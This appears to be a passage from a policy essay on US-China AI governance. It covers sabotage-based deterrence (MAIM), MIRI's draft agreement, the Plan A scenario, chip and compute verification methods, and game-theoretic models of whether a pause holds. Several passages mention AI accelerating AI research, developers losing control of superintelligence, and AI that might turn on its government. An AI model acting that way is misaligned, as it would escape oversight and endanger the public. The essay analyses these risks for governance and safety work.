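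The assessment also supports part of their case. It suggests that AI is already a major cause of faster AI progress, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Experts at a July 2025 workshop had called automated research "a potential source of major strategic surprise", according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

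Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Transparency and security were therefore in tension even though Anthropic had invited METR in. METR could still publish its main conclusions, so the arrangement is a rough model for inspections that report a verdict and keep the evidence secret. But rival states would need an inspector that both trusted. Beijing would have to accept the inspector's verdict about an American company without seeing the evidence, and Washington would have to do the same for a Chinese company.

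### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would sabotage an American project even if it could see that the project had crossed the line, because the United States can deter sabotage too. They note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war. Most governments also see training an AI model as normal and an attack on a data centre as outrageous.

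Wildeford and Delaney compare deterrence by sabotage with nuclear deterrence, in which each side can see an attack coming, knows who launched it and can be confident of hitting back. Hendrycks and Khoja call this the wrong test because their scheme relies on stopping a project in advance rather than retaliating afterwards, so it can work even if nobody can prove who was responsible. They also expect attitudes to change, since nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

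Their answer deals with part of the objection. A saboteur does not need to retaliate, but it must survive the victim's retaliation. Secrecy is the obvious protection, but the more deniable the sabotage is, the less it can serve as a warning. A victim that mistakes it for an ordinary technical failure learns nothing about its rival's red lines, and agreed escalation steps work only if each side recognises the other's moves.

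MIRI also questions whether sabotage would be enough. A threat to make a project fail is deterrence by denial, and it works only if failure is very likely. For example, a government that valued dominance at 100 would go ahead with a project that cost 5 unless sabotage cut the chance of success below 5 percent. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly, though these were only a few games. If sabotage merely delays a project, a rival has to threaten wider punishment to deter it, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and that is much more likely to start a war.

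Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is still useful. A state that insisted on racing would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it also refused to negotiate, other states would have clear evidence of its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe a state would keep racing under these conditions.

Delay could give states time to reach an agreement. But the original argument concluded that no state would race, and slowing a race falls short of that. Two states that sabotage each other while continuing to race are not showing restraint in any useful sense.

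### Should data centres be exposed or protected?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, think that trying to maintain this standoff would do harm. They published their critique soon after the MAIM paper, and Mazarr restates it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Each would study the other's progress with an intensity "verging on paranoia", and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state close to superintelligence would also have a reason to hurry, because it could block the attack once it got there.

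Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that states that cannot see what their rivals are doing would be tempted to strike early even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that agreed escalation steps and inspections would reduce the temptation. This is persuasive against critics who offer no alternative, but Mazarr offers one. Under his plan, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would gather better intelligence and keep investing so that neither fell far behind. They would also protect and disperse their data centres and prepare society to withstand AI-related disasters.

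Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, likewise want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to deter conflict. Both RAND proposals treat protected data centres as stabilising, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that fortifies its data centres and refuses to talk is showing that it means to dominate. Without inspections, a rival could not easily tell whether a government feared sabotage or was planning to race.

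Both camps appeal to the Cold War and can find support there. Under the ABM Treaty, the superpowers left their cities exposed to missiles but protected their weapons in silos and submarines. A large AI data centre resembles a city because millions of people may depend on its services, but it also resembles a weapon because its owner may be using it to develop a decisive one. Leaving it exposed encourages caution if it is like a city, but invites a first strike if it is like a missile. The ABM Treaty is therefore not enough to decide whether states should fortify data centres.

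Mazarr is confident in resilience because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would let one country dominate. METR's findings fit the expectation of small steps, since they show an acceleration without a clear threshold. They fit less well with his expectation that the process will be slow. If progress keeps accelerating, a gradual process could still outpace governments that take years to build new defences.

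### How far the nuclear comparison carries

Hendrycks and Khoja say they compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence mainly to explain it, and think MAIM is closer to American efforts to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons. But Iran is much weaker than the United States and has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A better historical test is what states did when a dangerous rival was about to gain a bomb, or already had the only one. As the MAIM paper mentions, the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but never did so. The Soviet Union had few means of ending the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 by force, and instead used spies to help it build its own bomb.

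Copying could be the more likely response to an AI lead too. In the reply to Wildeford and Delaney, the MAIM author says stealing a model is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. But unlike a threat to disable projects, theft leaves two states with the dangerous technology instead of one.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, is developed by private companies and is hard to detect, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful in three ways that don't require the two technologies to be very similar. It provides concepts for describing how rivals interact, helps identify policies that are unlikely to work for AI, and makes ambitious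 proposals easier to discuss.

By that standard, the comparison has been useful for MAIM, since critics found many of its weak points by asking what nuclear deterrence had that AI lacks. The comparison is a much less reliable guide to policy. A work by Baum and colleagues, which Hatz reviews, also starts from deterrence but recommends nearly the opposite of MAIM. It proposes that states threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers can coexist.

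The maintenance claim requires the nuclear and AI cases to be more alike than Hatz's three uses do, because it predicts that what helped in one will help in the other. Even in the nuclear case, scholars disagree about how much of the maintenance had to be joint. The superpowers also signed the ABM Treaty when each already had a large arsenal and could see the other's. In another study in the review, Boudreaux and colleagues similarly think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in limits. They doubt that the major powers will reach a comparable agreement on AI until those powers agree on what stability would mean. So far, neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly proposed leaving its own data centres vulnerable to sabotage.

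## Proposals for a verified pause in AI development

Some researchers want to replace the threat of sabotage with a treaty. The United States and China would stop making frontier AI more capable, and each would check that the other had stopped. MIRI, the group that criticised MAIM, published a draft agreement in 2025. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. Both proposals would require far more of the two governments than the dialogue they have begun.

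### MIRI's draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which they think could take decades. Their draft agreement limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations).

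| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Needs no approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training for an existing model | Forbidden |

Some well-known models already exceed the ceiling, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. But people could keep using existing models.

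To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared building. Each country would have 120 days to find these groups and submit a register of them. It would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

The chip rule helps enforce the training limits. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about a week for a run of 10²² FLOP and about two years for 10²⁴. A hidden stock of 1,000 H100s could finish the larger run in 12 days.

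Limits on chips would not be enough for long, because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run small enough to need no approval could produce a model as capable as one trained today with 10²⁴ operations. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and spies.

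Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each has a veto. The council approves challenge inspections by consensus, so on a literal reading each country could block a search of its own territory. The chemical weapons treaty is stricter, since three-quarters of its council must vote to stop a search. The MIRI draft partly compensates for this weakness by protecting each country's own intelligence gathering.

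Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They expect it to appear if leaders come to understand the danger, and they suggest starting with smaller steps that build confidence.

### Plan A

Plan A would let AI keep improving for several years before pausing it. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A*:

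1. In the late 2020s, the United States and China trace nearly all AI chips and move them into data centres that each other's inspectors can audit.
2. In the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a ceiling on capability, which the two countries raise together.
3. In the mid-2030s, they pause at the level of the best human experts and put those AIs to work on safety research.
4. Around 2040, they let development continue if the research has succeeded.

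Companies would have to publish how they train their models, but customers' conversations would stay private. The pause could continue indefinitely if the safety problems remained unsolved, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. It thinks a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead, because the open projects would stay far ahead of it. MIRI's design can tolerate fewer hidden chips because it stops frontier development. If a country had chips equivalent to five million H100s and hid 1.5 percent of them, the hidden chips would equal 75,000 H100s and could complete a forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about four hours. Scher and colleagues therefore argue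 that the number of unmonitored chips matters, not just their share of the total.

A different weakness of Plan A is that compute would keep growing while the deal held. If the deal collapsed, the race would restart with far more chips. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, says that total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

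The AI Futures Project proposes destroying the new compute if the deal fails. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres. Or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without attacking its homeland. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this a version of MAIM. It would be clearer than improvised sabotage because both sides would have agreed to it beforehand. But by the mid-2030s in the scenario, AI does most of the work and only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. A government that destroyed its rival's data centres would wreck the economy that depended on them, and could expect its rival to retaliate in kind. The threat might be frightening enough to deter a breach, but a government would find it hard to carry out if the breach were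 ambiguous.

The scenario assumes the United States has the political will. Alexander explains that it deliberately has the United States make only good choices, while other countries behave as they naturally would, including by trying to cheat. The authors think China might agree because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. They put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20 percent.

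Kokotajlo does not expect a signed treaty to be enough. In the interview (Rodriguez and Cox 2026), he compares Plan A to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. Under the plan, hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact, settling details as they arose, even while the two countries spied on each other. This is the most demanding form of maintenance anyone has proposed for AI. The wartime alliance is a discouraging precedent, since it broke down soon after the allies defeated their common enemy.

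### How inspectors could check

A state can do some of the monitoring alone. The largest AI data centres use as much electricity as a power station produces, so they are hard to hide from satellites. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so sales records show where most chips went. In the 1920s, navies similarly counted each other's battleships.

These methods work less well for small groups of chips. One photograph of a hidden data centre would establish a violation, but no search can prove that a secret site does not exist. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, lists this uneven burden of proof among the main difficulties.

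Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out how they are being used, because the same hardware can run existing models for customers or train a stronger one. At present, inspectors would have to be on site, with access to the software and its records. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart concluded in an earlier MIRI report that such access can often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet. But it would expose a great deal, so the transparency–security trade-off applies here too.

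Engineers are working on methods that would expose less. One is to slow down the connections between racks of chips. In ordinary training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, while a rack that serves customers mostly sends out text. If inspectors removed the fast cables and capped the remaining traffic at 10 megabytes a second per rack, a rack would need more than a day to send one full update for a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. However, developers have found ways to train with much less communication, though nobody has shown how well these would work for the largest models.

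Inspectors could also record what enters and leaves each rack, then rerun a random sample to check that approved software produced the results. If they reran one computation in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching someone who ran 1,000 illicit computations, and a 99 percent chance with 5,000. A large training run requires far more than 5,000. For the comparison to work, the software must give identical results each time, which engineers can already achieve with modest overhead. Getting both sides to trust the machine that reruns the work is harder. The inspectors need to know that the owner has not rigged it, and the owner needs to know that it will not leak trade secrets or customers' messages.

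Regularly wiping each rack's memory would make it harder to train a model little by little. In an early test by the engineering company Amodo Design, one wipe reportedly took about a day and missed more than 100 terabytes.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) distinguishes between methods that a state can use alone, methods that need access to a rival's sites, and methods that need special hardware. Many of the hardware methods do not yet exist in a form that rivals would trust.

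| What inspectors need to know | What they could use now | What engineers must still build or prove |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Satellites, electricity use, sales records, spies | Reliable tracking of small groups of chips |
| Whether a declared list is accurate | Visits and serial numbers | Chips that report their own location and resist tampering |
| What the chips are doing | Inspectors on site with access to code and records | Checks that keep models and customers' data secret |
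| Whether anyone is doing banned research | Interviews, whistleblowers, spies | Lie detectors that both sides trust |

The AI Futures Project expects the hardware for Plan A to take one or two years to develop. It estimates an initial cost of several billion dollars, plus 0.1 to 1 percent of the price of each new data centre. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* gives priority to equipment that would restrict existing data centres to serving customers. Some work on this has begun. Until it is finished, a government that agreed to a pause would have to choose between letting a rival's inspectors see its most valuable technology and accepting weaker proof.

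### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Even a pause that inspectors can verify may become harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader, and the rest comes from its own research. If only the leader paused, the follower would have less left to learn from it as the gap narrowed, so catching up would take 12 months instead of six.

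If both countries stop developing more capable AI but keep buying chips, the gap between their models stays the same. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute only doubles research speed, so research speed doubles every twelve months. A follower that secretly resumed work two years into the pause would therefore catch up much faster than one that cheated at the start. The leader would have that catch-up time to respond, minus any time it needs to restart its own work.

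Gan uses a prisoner's dilemma with these illustrative payoffs:

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The two countries choose a level of monitoring, m, which is the average number of times a month that monitoring would detect a secret programme. Each pays 27m for it. If one country discovers a breach within the response window, w months, it resumes its own programme and both get 1.0. The chance that a breach goes unnoticed for the whole window is e^(−mw), so pausing is at least as good as cheating when

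2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw), or mw ≥ 0.383.

Each country gains 1.5 from the pause (2.5 − 1.0), so it will spend at most 1.5 on monitoring. Monitoring costs 27m, so m can be at most 0.0556. With m at that limit, deterring a breakout requires a response window of at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout would cost more than either country gains, and cooperation would not be possible.

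| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Below the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | no |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would think it worth the price. The date depends heavily on the assumptions:

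| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never holds |

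Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, and so more valuable to both countries. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts for as long as the model applies. A country that started cheating after month 31.8 of a 36-month pause could not catch up before the scheduled restart.

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The model assumes that every discovery is true and public, which leaves out the false alarms that make MAIM dangerous. It also fixes the window for detecting a breach by the leader at 12 months. If that window shrank too, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

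The model also includes the assumption that being overtaken during the pause is decisive. In Gan's scenario, though, a follower that cheated from the start would pass the leader only temporarily, and the leader would still finish first after its scheduled restart. The follower would gain much from cheating only if a short lead were useful in itself, for example in a war.

Deterrence in this model is also weaker than governments might want. Inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of catching a breach in time, so a country that cheats has a 68 percent chance of success. To cut that chance to 10 percent, each country would have to give up about 5.2 even at the start, more than three times what it gains from the pause.

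Gan counts the money spent on inspections but not the secrets they reveal, which Coe and Vaynman considered the main obstacle to arms control. We can roughly account for this loss by assuming that inspections would expose secrets worth 0.3 to each country. The gain left to pay for monitoring would then fall from 1.5 to 1.2, the shortest acceptable window would lengthen to about 8.6 months, and cooperation would end at around month 12 instead of month 18.9.

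Plan A's pause would last about five years, longer than cooperation lasts in any of these examples. Plan A addresses the problem by providing for the destruction of new compute, since a party that cheated would lose its new chips and the extra speed they gave it. Freezing the chip supply would stop the window from shrinking without destroying anything, but it would give up much of the growth that Plan A promises in order to win support.

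### How a pause would end

A treaty can collapse because members disagree about when it should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed earlier agreements, including the Washington naval treaty and the ABM Treaty, and found none that specified conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly dealt with members who wanted to leave early.

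Finke assumes a limit on training compute that members could raise in stages. A good condition for raising it should reflect the real danger, leave governments some freedom, be easy to verify and have worked before, in that order of importance. The options do well on different criteria:

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| None, unless all members agree | Easy to verify | The limits could outlast the danger |
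| A fixed date, with a vote on renewal | Easy to verify, with many precedents | Developers can prepare to race when the date arrives |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Lets a government protect itself | Others may reject its reasons, as happened when North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty |
| Experts judge that development is safe | Follows the danger most closely | Governments may disagree with the experts or try to influence them |

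Naval history supports the worry about fixed end dates, since Japan had many ships due for completion just after the naval limits expired. AI companies could likewise stockpile chips, data and research plans to use once a pause ends.

Finke recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. Governments could then sign before agreeing on what "safe" meant, but that argument, the hardest one, would be postponed until companies had spent years lobbying over it. Possible conditions in MIRI's draft include a research field with years of success at making AI safe and a consensus that its methods would work for superintelligence.

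Members could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke based this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips to match the members and began building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would be free to respond by the time that data centre was ready. Among 86 international agreements in an earlier study, 28 percent had notice periods of four months or less. The ABM Treaty required six months and the Washington treaty two years.

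A short notice period helps the country that leaves, but the others need time to react. Four months might be enough if the withdrawing country gave notice before it began preparing, because the others could then start preparing at the same time. But it could prepare in secret first, as the Soviet Union did before resuming nuclear tests in 1961. Inspectors would therefore have to look for preparations as well as forbidden training.

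### Whether racing alone is tempting

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, the stag hunt described in the first section, rather than the prisoner's dilemma that Gan starts from. A government would race only if it believed that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. But if it did, rivals might go to war to stop its development, developers in a hurry might lose control of it, and whoever controlled it could threaten democracy at home. Each side should therefore prefer a joint halt even to winning the race.

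Gan's formulas show where the two views part. They give a country that races alone a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. If that chance rose above 34 percent with the other inputs unchanged, racing alone would be worth less than a joint pause, and the game would become a stag hunt. At 40 percent, the payoffs would be:

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.4, 2.2 |
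| **A advances** | 2.2, 0.4 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Neither country would now want to cheat if its rival paused. But each should pause only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. So if Katzke and Futerman are right, the need to deter cheating falls more than the need for reassurance that the other side will pause.

Kokotajlo gives a reason to think they may be right about the danger. He argues that a government can control its own nuclear weapons, but its AI might turn on it or help a president become a dictator. However, the two governments will act on what they believe, and one that trusts its own companies to build superintelligence safely will see a prisoner's dilemma even if it is mistaken. If either government thinks this way, an agreement has to deter it from cheating. The cautious choice is to design inspections for the prisoner's dilemma, as MIRI and the AI Futures Project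 do. These inspections would also reassure governments in a trust dilemma, but would expose more secrets than reassurance alone might need.

A more dangerous race does not always make an agreement easier to enforce. Gan also ran the model with much higher risks, including an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries raced from the start. At those risks, the leader would rather stay paused than restart the race in response to a breakout, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research during the pause gradually made a restart less dangerous, and cooperation held only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

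### Doubts about an AI treaty

Vaynman and Volpe expected military AI to fall in their dead zone, where states need inspections but can't tolerate them. Both designs try to get around this by tracking chips, which are easier to count than software. Tracking helps inspectors find a data centre, but it helps much less in determining what the centre is used for. MIRI's research ban depends on watching people, and the only evidence of a breach may be an idea in somebody's notes. Scher and colleagues admit that authoritarian governments could misuse this surveillance, though they think uncontrolled superintelligence would concentrate power more.

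Governments may also lack the motive to agree to a pause. Weisiger argues that leaders in nuclear talks will not accept painful limits until they fear the alternative, and the argument applies at least as strongly to a danger that nobody has yet experienced. A crisis might quickly change leaders' minds, and both MIRI and the AI Futures Project say they want a plan ready for that moment. But a government negotiating in a crisis would have little time to build and test the equipment it needed.

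Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Slowing the United States would also slow China, because China learns much of what it knows from American progress. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company might catch up after only about six months of an American pause, while Gan's example assumes twelve. In Gan's simulation, a one-year pause by the leader alone reduced the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent, almost as much as a one-year joint pause, which reduced it to 27 percent. An agreement mattered more for a longer pause, and a two-year joint pause reduced the chance to 7 percent.

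Those low figures apply only if whichever country finishes first can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the risk is 94 percent after a one-year pause by the leader and 79 percent after a two-year joint pause. Starting the pause alone would also test China's intentions, but such a test can go badly. The Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme after Nixon had given up the American one.
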